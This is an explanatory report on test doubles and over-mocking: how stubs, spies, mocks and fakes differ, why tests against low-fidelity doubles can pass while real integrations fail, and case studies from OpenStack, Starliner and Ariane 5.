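# Test doubles and over-mocking: why tests pass while real integrations fail, and what follows for training AI agents

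## What is a test double, and how do stubs, fakes and mocks differ?

A test double is an object, function or service that replaces a real component while a programmer tests the code that uses it. For example, developers of an online shop that relies on a payment company to charge customers' cards can test their code against a few lines of code that imitate the company's responses. The name comes from film, where a stunt double replaces an actor in a dangerous scene. Developers of AI agents do something similar when they train or evaluate an agent on imitation tools, such as a pretend mailbox or bank, instead of live ones.

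A passing test of this sort shows that the code works with the double. Whether the code also works with the real component depends on how closely the double resembles it, and the double is based on what its writer believed about that component.

A *unit test* exercises one small piece of code, often a single function or class. Testers call that piece the *system under test*. Its *dependencies* are anything else it relies on, such as a database, the system clock or another company's server. An *integration test* runs the system under test together with one or more of its real dependencies. Most test doubles appear in unit tests, but an integration test can also use them in place of some dependencies.

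### The shop and its seam

Take a small shop whose checkout, in the programming language Python, looks like this:

```python
class CardDeclined(Exception):
    pass

class Order:
    def __init__(self, total):
        self.total = total        # in cents
        self.status = "new"

class Shop:
    def __init__(self, payments):
        self.payments = payments

    def checkout(self, order, card):
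        if order.total == 0:
            order.status = "empty"
            return
        try:
            self.payments.charge(card, order.total)
            order.status = "paid"
        except CardDeclined:
            order.status = "declined"
```

`Shop` is the system under test and `payments` is its dependency. In production, `payments` is a client that sends each charge over the network to the payment company and raises the error `CardDeclined` when the customer's bank refuses it.

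`Shop` never creates that client. Whoever sets up the shop passes the client in, so a test can pass in something else without changing the shop's code. Programmers call a place where they can make such a swap a *seam*. Trenk and Bly's *Test Doubles*, a chapter on testing practice at Google, describes passing in dependencies (dependency injection) as a common way to create one. If `Shop` built its own network client, a test in a language like Java couldn't replace it until somebody rewrote the class. This matters less in Python and JavaScript, where a test can overwrite a single function while the program runs.

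### Reasons to replace a dependency

Tests shouldn't charge real cards, and Trenk and Bly consider the transaction fees alone enough to rule it out. But developers also replace dependencies that would do no harm, usually to make tests faster. Meszaros (2007), in *Test Double Patterns*, a chapter of his book on automated testing, reports that his team's tests ran 50 times faster after it replaced a database with simple tables in memory. Speed matters not just because of the wait, but because developers run slow tests less often. The acceptable delay depends on the number of tests. Trenk and Bly reckon that an extra second per test is tolerable for five tests, but perhaps not for 500.

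Test doubles also help make tests repeatable. A test should give the same result every time it runs on the same code, but a test that contacts a real server can fail because the server is overloaded. When this happens often, developers stop trusting the tests and ignore failures. Meszaros gives the example of a test that checks whether a web page shows the word "Midnight" at the right time. The test hardly ever passes with the real system clock, but it passes at any hour with a double that always reports midnight.

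Doubles can also simulate rare events on demand. A payment company's service seldom goes down, but a programmer can write a double that always acts as if it were down.

### Five kinds of double

Meszaros sorted doubles into five kinds by their purpose in a test. The classification depends on the distinction between *indirect inputs* and *indirect outputs*. An indirect input is anything a dependency returns to the system under test, so called because the test does not supply it directly. An indirect output is anything the system under test sends to the dependency, which can't be checked from the result of the function the test called. For the shop, a declined card is an indirect input and the request to charge 1999 cents is an indirect output.

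A *dummy* handles neither. It fills a parameter that the test never uses. An order with a total of zero never gets as far as the payment step, so a test of that case can pass in Python's empty value:

```python
order = Order(total=0)
Shop(payments=None).checkout(order, card="4242")
assert order.status == "empty"
```

If someone later changed the shop to charge for empty orders, the call on `None` would crash and the test would fail. *The Little Mocker* (Martin, 2014) recommends dummies that return null for the same reason, because any use of one then shows up as an error.

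A *stub* controls the indirect inputs. It returns answers that its author fixed in advance, whatever the system under test sends.

```python
class DecliningStub:
    def charge(self, card, cents):
        raise CardDeclined()

class OutageStub:
    def charge(self, card, cents):
        raise TimeoutError()
```

A test that uses `DecliningStub` can confirm that the order ends up as "declined". `OutageStub` shows that `checkout` handles only `CardDeclined`, so an uncaught timeout crashes the program with the order still marked "new". After a real timeout, the shop would also have to find out whether the charge had gone through, which the stub doesn't specify. Meszaros calls a stub that injects errors a *saboteur* and one that supplies valid answers a *responder*.

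A *spy* is a stub that also records the calls it receives, so that the test can inspect the indirect outputs afterwards.

```python
class PaymentsSpy:
    def __init__(self):
        self.calls = []

    def charge(self, card, cents):
        self.calls.append((card, cents))
```

After the checkout, the test would include a line such as `assert spy.calls == [("4242", 1999)]`. Meszaros's example is an airline system that must write a log entry whenever a user removes a flight. Checking that the flight is gone doesn't show whether the system wrote the entry, so his test replaces the log with a spy and reads the entry from it.

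A *mock* also deals with indirect outputs, but the test states the expected calls before it runs the code, and the mock itself checks the actual calls against them.

```python
class PaymentsMock:
    def __init__(self, card, cents):
        self.expected = (card, cents)
        self.count = 0

    def charge(self, card, cents):
        assert (card, cents) == self.expected
        self.count += 1

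    def verify(self):
        assert self.count == 1
```

A wrong call to a mock fails immediately, and the error report points to the line that made it. A missing call is detected only when the test runs `verify` at the end. Failing early helps when many objects are connected. In *the end of endotesting*, North recalls a faulty message produced by eight connected objects. By mocking the outside system that received it, his team went directly to the object at fault. This works only if the failure reaches the test. If `checkout` caught every exception instead of only `CardDeclined`, it would also catch the mock's failed assertion, and Meszaros suggests using a spy for such code. Meszaros also distinguishes *strict* mocks, which fail when calls arrive in a different order from the one specified, from *lenient* mocks, which accept a different order.

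A *fake* does the dependency's job in a simplified way. An in-memory database is the stock example. For the shop, a fake might keep a balance for each card:

```python
class FakePayments:
    def __init__(self, balances):
        self.balances = balances    # cents available per card

    def charge(self, card, cents):
        if self.balances[card] < cents:
            raise CardDeclined()
        self.balances[card] -= cents
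```

If a test charges 3000 cents twice to a card that holds 5000, the fake accepts the first charge and rejects the second, although the test never scripted either answer. The fixed-answer stubs above cannot do this because they don't keep track of earlier calls. A fake takes more work to write, and a complicated one may need its own tests. As of 2014, Martin had not written one in over thirty years, but Trenk and Bly usually choose a fake first when the real dependency is impractical.

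### Checking the result or checking the calls

In *Mocks Aren't Stubs*, Fowler focuses on a second difference, which is how a test checks that the code worked. With *state verification*, the test runs the code and then checks the resulting state of the system under test and its dependencies. With *behaviour verification*, the test checks which calls the system under test made. (Trenk and Bly call these "state testing" and "interaction testing".) Fowler's example is an order filled from a warehouse. One version of the test counts the remaining stock, and the other checks that the order sent the warehouse a request to remove the right number of bottles.

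The shop allows the same comparison. First, a test by state, using the fake:

```python
def test_checkout_takes_the_money():
    payments = FakePayments({"4242": 5000})
    order = Order(total=1999)
    Shop(payments).checkout(order, "4242")
    assert order.status == "paid"
    assert payments.balances["4242"] == 3001
```

And by behaviour, using the mock:

```python
def test_checkout_makes_one_charge():
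    payments = PaymentsMock("4242", 1999)
    order = Order(total=1999)
    Shop(payments).checkout(order, "4242")
    assert order.status == "paid"
    payments.verify()
```

Both tests pass on the code above. Suppose a programmer changes `checkout` so that it makes two charges, one of 1000 cents and one of 999. The first test still passes, since the balance still ends at 3001, but the second fails at the first charge. If the shop has promised customers a single line on their bank statement, the mock has caught a real fault. If the number of charges doesn't matter, the test has failed over an implementation detail. Fowler's main worry about behaviour verification is that it ties tests to such details, which makes working code harder to reorganise.

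Trenk and Bly raise another objection, using the example of a class that sorts numbers. A test with a mock sorting routine can show that the class called the routine, but not that the numbers came out in order, because the mock doesn't sort anything. In the shop example, the second test confirms that the code requested a charge of 1999 cents but doesn't check whether any money moved. The first test goes further by checking a balance, but that balance exists only in `FakePayments`.

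Some requirements are hard to check by state. Fowler's example is a cache, which stores recent answers so that a program doesn't have to ask for them again. A cache returns the same results whether or not it saved any work, so a test has to count the calls to the source behind it. Fowler, Trenk and Bly all accept behaviour verification in such cases. Testers disagree about how far to use it beyond them. The "classical" school keeps real dependencies where it can, while the "mockist" school replaces most of them.

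### How the names arose, and why they still clash

*Responsibility Driven Design with Mock Objects*, published in Methods & Tools, traces the idea of mock objects to a group of British developers in 1999. Their manager had told them to stop adding methods to their classes purely so that tests could read the classes' internal state. They got round the ban by checking the calls that an object made to its neighbours. Mackinnon, Freeman and Craig (2000) presented the technique in *Endo-Testing* at XP2000, a conference on Extreme Programming, a style of development that relies heavily on unit tests. "Endo" means "inside" and refers to the way the test reaches the code from within, through the objects that the code calls.

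The early vocabulary was loose. The abstract of the 2000 paper describes mock objects as "dummy implementations", though the later scheme treats dummies and mocks as different things. Meszaros (2004) already used "test double" as the general term, but he still used "mock object" for both doubles that control inputs and doubles that observe outputs. Fowler published the first version of his essay in July 2004 and revised it in January 2007 to match the vocabulary of Meszaros's book, which came out that year. The five names above have been the closest thing to a standard since then.

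Writers use these terms inconsistently. In *Mocks, Fakes, Stubs and Dummies*, Meszaros compared other authors' usage and found that some use "fake", "dummy" or "mock" for what he calls a stub. Even Fowler's essay is inconsistent. It defines a spy as a stub that records how the code called it, and gives the example of an e-mail service that counts its messages, but a few paragraphs later it calls an almost identical service a stub. Martin treats the kinds as nested, so that every mock is a spy, every spy is a stub and every stub is a dummy, while fakes are separate. Enterprise Craftsmanship's *Stubs vs Mocks* distinguishes mocks from stubs partly by whether programmers make them with a tool or by hand, a criterion that Meszaros's definitions don't include.

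Software tools have added to the muddle. A *mocking framework* is a library that creates doubles on request, so that programmers need not write a class for each. Python's is called `unittest.mock`, and it can replace the whole of `DecliningStub` with two lines:

```python
payments = Mock()
payments.charge.side_effect = CardDeclined()
```

The object's type is `Mock`, but here it is a stub, because it supplies an answer and the test doesn't check the calls. Mockito, a popular Java framework, also departs from the original meaning of "mock". According to North, the mocks of 2000 failed immediately on an unexpected call, whereas Mockito's record the calls and let the test check them later, which is how Meszaros describes a spy. In everyday speech, "mocking" means using any kind of double, which is why Trenk and Bly avoid the word. A complaint about too much mocking may therefore be about tests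 that check too many calls or tests that replace too many dependencies with doubles of any kind. These problems often occur together but have different solutions.

### Fidelity

Trenk and Bly use *fidelity* to mean how closely a double's behaviour resembles that of the real thing. Their extreme example of low fidelity is a database double that discards everything the program saves and always returns nothing, so hardly any test that used it would be worth running.

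A double can rarely match the original perfectly, and a perfect match would often defeat the purpose, since a double as slow and expensive as the original saves no time or money. Trenk and Bly want a fake to match the real dependency in the behavior the test relies on. For any input, it should return the same output and make the same changes of state. If a real database reports an error when a program saves a second item under an existing ID, the fake must do so too. But a fake for a hashing function (which turns data into a short identifying code) need not produce the real codes if the test only requires different data to get different codes. The fake's speed usually need not match either, unless the test measures speed. They also want a fake to raise an error when a program tries to use a feature the fake lacks, so that the programmer learns at once that it is unsuitable for the test.

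By that measure, `FakePayments` is good enough for some tests but not for others. A real bank refuses cards for many reasons besides an empty account, but the shop treats all refusals alike, so the fake needs only one reason. A test of how the shop handles an outage would need something else, because the fake never goes down.

It is harder to guard against differences between the double and the real code that the double's author doesn't know about. The shop, for example, sends its totals in cents. If the payment company's interface expects dollars, an order for $19.99 becomes a charge of $1,999, and tests using any of the doubles above would still pass. Mackinnon and colleagues warned in 2000 that a mock might return an angle in degrees where the real code used radians. Fowler likewise warns that when mocks have wrong expectations, every unit test can pass despite a real error. Meszaros therefore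 recommends at least one test that runs without a double, and Trenk and Bly recommend running the same tests against both the fake and the original (*contract tests*).

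## How can a test pass when the real integration would fail?

A passing test shows that the code under test works with the double. That result applies to the real dependency only if the double and the dependency behave the same way on every call the code makes.

In a repeatable test, the first call the code makes to its dependency depends only on what the test gave it. If the test double returns the same answer the real dependency would have, the code continues in the same way and makes the same second call. If the answers match for every call, the test's result is the same as it would have been with the real dependency. But if the real dependency would have answered one call differently, the code might have taken another path from that point, and the test gives no information about that path.

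As with fidelity in general, agreement here covers state changes as well as answers, but only those that affect C or the test's checks. The condition applies only to the calls C makes during the test. C may make other calls in production, but a test with the real dependency wouldn't cover those either.

Running more tests against D′ can reveal more faults in C, but it can't show that D and D′ agree, because D never runs. To get evidence that they agree, a programmer has to run D, read its source code or rely on its documentation.

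### One author, one mistake

The same programmer often writes the code and the double. If she wrongly believes that the payment company takes amounts in dollars, her shop will send dollars and her double will expect them, so the test will pass. If another programmer had read the documentation separately and written the double, the two might have disagreed about the unit, and the test would have failed. But a second programmer doesn't help if the documentation is wrong. In *Testing with Doubles, or why Mocks are Stupid*, a series of blog posts about Java, Ruka warns that an object's actual behaviour can differ from its documented behaviour. He uses doubles only when he has no alternative.

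An assumption about units can easily go unnoticed in a test. In an example from Trenk and Bly, a test processes a payment of `Money.dollars(500)` and checks that the credit card server received the number 500. The test never specifies the server's unit, so if the server counts in cents, the customer pays $5. Trenk and Bly later rewrite the test because it stubs too many functions, but their improved version still contains the 500 without a unit.

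### What the author can get wrong

The simplest mistakes are about *names and signatures* (a signature is the list of arguments a function takes). A wrong method name usually fails on the first real call, which makes it easy to trace. Mistakes about *units and formats* can go unnoticed for longer, because the real service may accept the call and do the wrong thing.

Authors can also be wrong about *state*, meaning what the dependency keeps between calls. A program that saves an item to a real database can fetch it again. With stubs, the author has to script the fetched result by hand, and nothing forces it to match what was saved. In Ruka's example, which involves no saving, a Java object that represents a web request has two methods for reading the same form data. If a stub supplies the data through only one method, the other returns null, which would never happen with a real request.

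*Errors* are harder to learn about in advance. Java makes programmers declare some of the errors a method can raise, but Ruka notes that methods very often raise others, which the documentation may not mention. He sees no way to discover these except to use the real dependency and copy the results into the double. Programmers can also find them by reading the source code if it is available, but a payment company's usually isn't.

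*Order and timing* matter because some answers depend on when a call arrives. *Advanced error handling*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, describes the *idempotency key*, an identifier that the client attaches to one operation. If the client repeats a request with the same key, Stripe returns the earlier result instead of charging again. But Stripe promises to keep keys for only 24 hours, and once a key is gone, a repeated request can cause a second charge. If the repeat arrives while Stripe is still working on the original, the client may get an error with an instruction to wait. A fake that answers instantly and keeps its keys forever reproduces neither case.

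Finally, a double that was accurate when written can become wrong as the real dependency changes, which is called *drift*. *The Problem with Mocks* (2017) describes drift as most likely when someone changes a dependency and forgets to update the code that uses it, because tests with mocks still pass. Stripe's 24-hour rule, for example, belongs to version 1 of its programming interface, while version 2 has a 30-day window and repeats earlier results differently. A fake that was accurate for version 1 would be wrong for a shop that had moved to version 2.

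Drift can also preserve useless code. Ruka describes programs that handle a response the real dependency no longer returns. The double still returns it, so the tests pass and the code looks necessary. He says this is very hard to untangle in a large program with many doubles.

### False passes and false failures

A *permissive* double produces false passes because it accepts calls that the real dependency would reject, or succeeds where the real one can fail. A double can also be too strict and produce false failures, by rejecting valid calls or returning answers that the real dependency never gives. Ruka gives the example of a Java method that never returns null. Mockito's doubles often return null by default, so a test may crash in a way that could not happen in production.

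The same double can crash on input the real service would handle and accept input it should reject. `FakePayments` from the previous section checks only that the card's balance covers the charge, then subtracts the charge. It crashes with a `KeyError` if the card number isn't in its table, whereas a payment company would more likely report a declined card. It also accepts a charge of −500 cents, which adds 500 cents to the customer's balance.

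False failures take time to investigate, but they lead a developer to find and correct the faulty double, whereas a false pass gives nobody a reason to look. This is a reason to prefer strict doubles, and it explains the advice that a fake should raise an error when a program uses a feature the fake lacks. However, a developer who is tired of the false failures that strict doubles cause may loosen the double too far or add production code to handle a null that never occurs in production.

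### Mocks that accept any call

The doubles that Python's mocking library creates by default are about as permissive as a double can be. According to the documentation of Python's *unittest.mock*, a mock creates attributes and methods whenever the program asks for them:

```python
>>> from unittest.mock import Mock
>>> payments = Mock()
>>> payments.chrage("4242", 2000)
<Mock name='mock.chrage()' id='...'>
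```

A misspelled call such as `payments.chrage(...)` succeeds on a Python mock, even though no payment client has a method with that name. The call returns another mock, which Python treats as true, so code such as `if payments.chrage(...)` continues as though the payment had gone through. This is convenient because the programmer doesn't have to describe the dependency. But Python's documentation warns that if someone renames the methods of a class, tests that mock the class will still pass for code that uses the old names, so "your tests can all pass even though your code is broken".

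The library's partial remedy is called *autospec*. It builds the mock from the real class. Suppose the payment company supplies this client:

```python
class PaymentsClient:
    def charge(self, card, amount):
        ...    # sends the request over the network
```

A mock with the same specification behaves differently from a bare one:

```python
>>> from unittest.mock import create_autospec
>>> payments = create_autospec(PaymentsClient, instance=True)
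>>> payments.chrage("4242", 2000)      # AttributeError
>>> payments.charge("4242")            # TypeError
>>> payments.charge("4242", "lots")    # accepted
```

Autospec rejects the misspelt name and the missing amount, but it accepts "lots" as an amount because it checks only the number and names of the arguments. A weaker option, `spec`, checks method names but not arguments.

Autospec improves on a hand-written double by taking names and signatures from D rather than from the author's beliefs. *The Problem with Mocks* says that a complete solution would also have to copy the real object's return values, side effects and behaviour, and change whenever the real class changed. Autospec does follow changes to the names and arguments in the class, since it reads the class when the test runs. But for an outside service, that class is only the client installed on the developer's computer. If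 the payment company changed its unit from cents to dollars on its servers, `PaymentsClient` could stay the same.

Autospec can also be too strict. Python programs often create an object's attributes while setting the object up, and autospec can't see these by looking at the class, so a test that uses one fails even though the real object has it. Autospec is too lenient when an attribute starts out as `None`, Python's empty value, because it replaces the attribute with an ordinary mock, which accepts anything. Inspecting a class can also run some of its code by accident. Python leaves autospec off by default because of such limitations.

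### Assertions that checked nothing

The same permissiveness once affected the checks themselves. A Python test checks a call with a method of the mock, such as `assert_called_once_with`. In older versions of the library, misspelling the method's name created a new attribute on the mock. The test then passed no matter what the code had done, so it didn't even show that C worked with D′.

OpenStack, a large open-source project for running cloud computing services, discovered many such tests in July 2015. Collins (2015), in *Fix it friday! [mock failure in CI]*, announced a new version of `mock`, the separately distributed edition of the library, that raised an error when a test called an unknown method whose name began with "assert". Many of the project's unit test jobs failed as a result. One test had called `assert_called_onec_with`, and others had called `assert_called`, which sounds right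 but did not exist at the time. Collins reported that a big chunk of the failing tests had not been testing anything, and that none of the failures he had examined so far came from a bug in the new version. Some failures had other causes, such as tests that relied on a private part of the library, so the number of failures overstates the number of empty tests.

OpenStack's developers had already dealt with one form of the mistake in Nova, the part of the project that manages virtual machines. Some of Nova's tests called `assert_called_once`, another plausible name for a method that did not then exist. *mock.assert_called_once() is not a valid method* replaced those calls and added an automatic check that searched the test files for that exact text. Two of the repaired tests concerned snapshots of a virtual machine's disk, and neither had previously checked that the program requested the disk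 image in the right format.

In November 2014 a contributor copied the check to Cinder, OpenStack's storage service. The repaired assertions exposed further mistakes in some of the tests, as git-harry (2014) explained in *Fix calls to assert_called_once in unit tests*. In the same message, git-harry warned that the check covered only one specific case, though any misspelt method would have the same effect. The failures of July 2015 confirmed this. Benton (2015), in *Fix failures introduced by the new version of mock*, lists assertions that had been "silently passing" among the problems he repaired in Neutron, the networking service. The bug report *New mock release(1.1.0) broke unit/function tests* covers a number of other OpenStack components, including several client programs.

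These accounts show that the tests were empty, but not that they hid faulty code. The person who filed the bug report saw no major regression and expected to correct only the assertions. Yelp's *assert_called_once* (2015) argues that an empty test is still worse than none, because engineers spend time reading it, rely on it when they build new features, and copy the mistake into other tests.

Python's developers have since closed most of these gaps. The library now raises an error for unknown names that begin with "assert" or one of several common misspellings of it, and `assert_called` and `assert_called_once` have been real methods since Python 3.6. *Raise an AttributeError when the assert_ prefix is forgotten when using Mock* (Klein, 2023) extended the protection to names such as `called_once`. These checks don't cover the dependency's own methods, so a bare mock still accepts `chrage`.

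### What a timeout means

A test can be based on a wrong belief even when its author has spelt everything correctly and checked the calls in detail. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well AI models write doubles, uses a short Java test of a payment service as its introductory example. The code under test asks a bank to authorise a payment of 150.0, making up to three attempts and retrying only after a timeout. The test replaces the bank with a double that raises a timeout on the first call and returns "true" on the second.

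The listing includes two versions of the payment code. The correct one stops as soon as the bank accepts the payment, while the faulty one keeps looping and calls the bank a third time. Both report success, so checking the result can't distinguish them. But the test also requires exactly two calls to the bank, so the faulty version fails. This is a good use of a mock, since the extra call could authorise the payment a second time.

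The correct version can do that too, because a timeout means only that no reply arrived in time. If the request never reached the bank, a second attempt is right. But if the bank authorised the payment and the network lost the reply, a second attempt asks for another 150.0. Stripe warns in its documentation that after a failed connection, the client might not know whether Stripe carried out the request, even once it reconnects. The double in the listing keeps no record of payments, and its timeout behaves as though the bank had not charged the card, which may be false with a real bank. This criticism comes from comparing the listing with Stripe's documentation, not from Ning and colleagues, who use the listing to explain how mocks work.

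Stripe recommends repeating the request with the same idempotency key, and Adyen, another payment company, gives similar advice. The code in the listing sends no key. Stripe's client libraries can add keys automatically, but a program that retries by calling the library again must create its own key and send it with every attempt. The loop in the listing retries this way, so automatic keys would not necessarily protect it.

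The test would also reject some safer code. Without a key, a cautious program might stop after the timeout and mark the payment as unresolved until someone checked what happened. It would fail the test because it makes only one call and doesn't report success.

A fake that supported idempotency keys could still behave differently from Stripe. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* says the company saves the first result for each key, whether it was a success or a failure, and returns it to every later request with that key. This includes server errors. If the fake remembered only successful charges and ignored repeats of them, a retry after a server error could succeed in the test but would return the same error from Stripe. Stripe doesn't save errors that occur before it starts the operation, such as a rejection for sending too many requests.

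### Three bugs and four doubles

The shop from the previous section can show which doubles catch which mistakes. Assume that the payment company takes whole cents, that its client is the `PaymentsClient` above, and that a customer places an order for $20.00, which the shop stores as 2000 cents. Each of the following fragments replaces the line in `checkout` that charges the card:

```python
# A misspelt method
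self.payments.chrage(card, order.total)

# Dollars sent for cents
self.payments.charge(card, order.total // 100)

# A retry that can charge twice
try:
    self.payments.charge(card, order.total)
except TimeoutError:
    self.payments.charge(card, order.total)
```

The table compares a bare mock, a mock with autospec, a fake that tracks balances, and the payment company's test server, a copy of the service that accepts pretend cards. The entries are this report's own analysis, based on the code and Stripe's account of timeouts rather than an experiment.

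| Bug | Bare mock | Signature-checked mock | Stateful fake | Provider's test server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt method | Missed if the test checks only the order | Caught | Caught, unless the fake has the same wrong name | Caught |
| Dollars sent for cents | Missed | Missed | Missed if the fake also counts in dollars | Missed if the test checks only for success |
| Retry that charges twice | Missed | Missed | Missed unless the fake can charge and then time out | Missed unless the test loses a reply |

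If `checkout` calls `chrage` instead of `charge`, a bare mock accepts the call and `checkout` marks the order as paid. The test would catch the mistake if it also checked for a call to `charge`, but not if its author had copied the wrong name into the check. The signature-checked mock raises an error because the real class has no such method. The fake, an ordinary Python class, also raises an error, but if the author believed `chrage` was the correct name, the fake would probably have a method with that name too. A test that uses the provider's server runs the real client, so the program stops before sending anything.

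**The shop sends dollars where the company expects cents.** For a $20 purchase, the shop sends 20, and the company charges 20 cents. Both mocks accept the number. Asserting the amount doesn't help, because an author who thinks in dollars will write 20 in the assertion too. With the fake, the result depends on who wrote it. If a colleague built it to count in cents and gave the card 5000, a correct purchase would leave 3000, but the buggy shop leaves 4980 and the test fails. An author who thinks in dollars would start the card at 50 and expect 30, and the test would pass.

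The test server also accepts the payment, because 20 cents is a valid amount in this example, so a test that checks only whether the order is paid will pass. Somebody has to compare the price on the website with an amount that includes its unit, such as "$0.20" on the provider's payment page, to expose the mistake. The test data matters too. If the programmer had used exact division and a price of $19.99, the shop would have sent 19.99, and a provider that takes only whole cents would have rejected it.

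**The retry that charges twice.** A bare mock never times out unless the author tells it to, so a simple test doesn't reach the second attempt. The author can script a timeout followed by a success:

```python
payments.charge.side_effect = [TimeoutError(), None]
```

The shop then makes two calls and marks the order as paid, which is what the author expects. Autospec changes nothing here, because both calls have valid signatures. If the client required an idempotency key, autospec would reject a call without one. But it would accept a new key on each attempt, which can start a second charge.

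`FakePayments` doesn't time out either. An author who wanted to test the retry might extend it:

```python
class TimeoutFake(FakePayments):
    first = True

    def charge(self, card, cents):
        if self.first:
            self.first = False
            raise TimeoutError()
        super().charge(card, cents)
```

A card that starts with 5000 cents ends with 3000, as it should, and the test passes. The fake assumes that no money moves when a call times out. One more line changes that:

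```python
        if self.first:
            self.first = False
            super().charge(card, cents)    # the money moves
            raise TimeoutError()           # the reply is lost
```

Now the card ends with 1000 cents and the test fails, revealing the double charge. The fake could track money all along. The test missed the bug earlier only because the fake's author had not thought of a charge that succeeds and then appears to fail. An author who had thought of that would probably not have written the retry this way.

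The provider's test server counts the charges it makes, but it normally replies promptly, so the shop never retries. To catch the bug, the tester has to let the request reach the server and then block the reply. The shop would then retry and the server would record two payments of $20.00, but a test that checked only the order would still pass.

### Ten assumptions

A double for a real payment service relies on many more assumptions than these. Suppose it relies on ten, each is 95% likely to be right, and errors in them are independent. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that at least one is wrong. With twenty assumptions, that chance rises to 64%. To reduce it to 5% with ten assumptions, each would have to be about 99.5% likely to be right.

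The figures are illustrative, and real assumptions are seldom independent. An author who relied on an out-of-date manual may be wrong about several things at once. If each of ten assumptions has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is between 5% and 50%, depending on how often the errors occur together. A wrong assumption also doesn't always cause a failure, since the program may never make the call it concerns.

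The 40% is the same for ten tests or ten thousand if all their doubles are built on the same ten assumptions. A test with the real service can reduce it, but only for the assumptions that the test exercises. Any number of real payments would fail to reveal the faulty retry as long as every reply arrived on time.

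## Which documented failures did a stand-in hide?

The most detailed records of a stand-in hiding a fault come from spaceflight, because a lost or endangered spacecraft usually leads to an official inquiry. Engineers can't fly a mission in advance to test its software, so they depend on doubles, which they call *emulators* or *simulators*. One of these may replace a whole piece of hardware and the software inside it.

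### Starliner's missing thruster map

In December 2019 Boeing launched the first orbital test flight of Starliner, a capsule for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. Nobody was aboard. Starliner's crew module returns to Earth behind a heat shield, while its service module separates shortly before re-entry and burns up in the atmosphere. The service module then has to fire its thrusters to move clear of the crew module. Its propulsion controller coordinates that burn.

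The controller needs a *jet map*, which identifies the module's thrusters and valves for the software. Starliner requires two, one for the joined spacecraft and one for the service module after it separates. Boeing had based the controller on a design from another programme, and its engineers set up only the first map. John Mulholland, Boeing's manager for Starliner, told reporters from SpaceNews and other outlets in February 2020 that the documents defining the controller's interface had left out the second map.

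A test of the separation sequence could have exposed the omission. But Boeing used an emulator in its qualification test of that part of the software, because the real controller was in New Mexico, where engineers were using it to test-fire the thrusters. In Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*, Mulholland explains that the emulator didn't have the correct jet map either, so the test didn't reveal the omission.

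The fault came to light only because an unrelated error in the capsule's clock had disrupted the start of the mission, which led NASA and Boeing to check the software for the other phases of the flight. By then the controller was back in the lab. Engineers reran the separation sequence on it, found the mapping error and sent a correction to the capsule about three hours before landing. Without the correction, the service module could have struck the crew module and damaged its heat shield. The investigators' first findings, published in NASA's *SpaceX Crew Dragon Arrives for Demo-2 Mission* (2020), credit the engineers on the ground with preventing the loss of the vehicle.

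Boeing ran the sequence once with the stand-in and once with the real part, and only the second run exposed the fault. Few failures offer such direct evidence, but the comparison isn't perfect because the engineers were looking for mistakes the second time and may have examined the results more closely.

The press accounts also disagree about where the map was missing. According to NASASpaceflight (2020), a news site independent of NASA, the real hardware had the correct map, but the emulator was left over from other Boeing programmes and nobody had updated it for Starliner. Spaceflight Now reports that the controller itself had the wrong map. All of these outlets were reporting the same briefing, so they are effectively one source, and Mulholland worked for the company that made the mistake. The accounts agree that the emulator lacked the correct map and that the test on the hardware found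 the error.

The disagreement affects what would have helped. If the emulator was out of date, updating it would have been enough. But if the interface documents omitted the second map, engineers building a new emulator from them could easily have repeated the omission.

In response, Boeing promised to specify which hardware must be in the lab for each qualification test. The joint review by NASA and Boeing asked in March 2020 for emulators "similar enough to the actual flight system" to expose problems. Its final list had 80 recommendations, 21 of them on testing and simulation, as Burghardt (2020) reported in *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation*. Another 35 concerned processes and operations, including wider participation in reviews. NASA had already said that there was no simple cause and that several of Boeing's quality checks could have found the defects,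 so the emulator hid a mistake that other checks had also missed.

The clock error had a different testing cause. Starliner copied the time from its Atlas V rocket too early in the countdown, which left its mission clock about 11 hours wrong. According to *Automated Software for Crewed Spacecraft* (Dempsey, Van Cise et al., 2020), a paper by the flight directors, the capsule used this clock directly only for the engine burn that would put it into orbit. The clock showed that the time for the burn had already passed, so the burn didn't happen. Controllers got the capsule into orbit with manual commands, but this used so much fuel that the capsule could no longer reach the space station.

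Boeing and the rocket's operator had tested the launch together, but they ended each test when the capsule separated from the rocket. Mulholland said a test a few minutes longer would have revealed the missed burn. Boeing had divided the mission into shorter tests because a single run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours. A test that stopped before the burn wouldn't have exposed the clock error, even with perfect emulators.

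### Ariane 5 and its simulated sensors

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the loss to the *inertial reference system*, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The system sent its measurements to the main computer, which steered the rocket by swivelling its engine nozzles. The rocket carried two identical units so that one could take over if the other failed.

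Engineers had reused the system almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4. The part of its software that aligned the sensors before launch served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because of an Ariane 4 requirement. During that time it converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large.

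The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. The backup unit failed first, and the active unit failed about a twentieth of a second later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight measurements. The computer swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the resulting forces tore the rocket apart.

Engineers had simulated the complete flight many times on the ground. In these *closed-loop* simulations, the main computer's steering commands changed the motion of a simulated rocket, and that motion determined the next measurements the computer received. The simulations included many pieces of real equipment, but software modules replaced the two inertial units and imitated their output, so the faulty conversion never ran. Engineers connected a real unit to the main computer in some other tests, but the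 board understood these to be only basic checks of wiring and communication.

The project had originally intended to include real units and feed them artificial signals through a test connector. It dropped this plan in 1992 for four reasons:

- Engineers expected tests of the units on their own to have qualified them fully.
- The facility's electronics couldn't produce signals precise enough to check the navigation software.
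- The units worked in cycles of one millisecond and the simulation in cycles of six, which made them hard to connect.
- Only a model allowed engineers to simulate failures of a unit.

The last of these is a standard argument for doubles, but a model fails only in the ways its developers programmed. The board found that people in the Ariane programme thought mainly about random hardware failures, for which a second unit is a sensible remedy. A model built on that view would probably not have included a failure in which the rocket's normal flight disabled both units.

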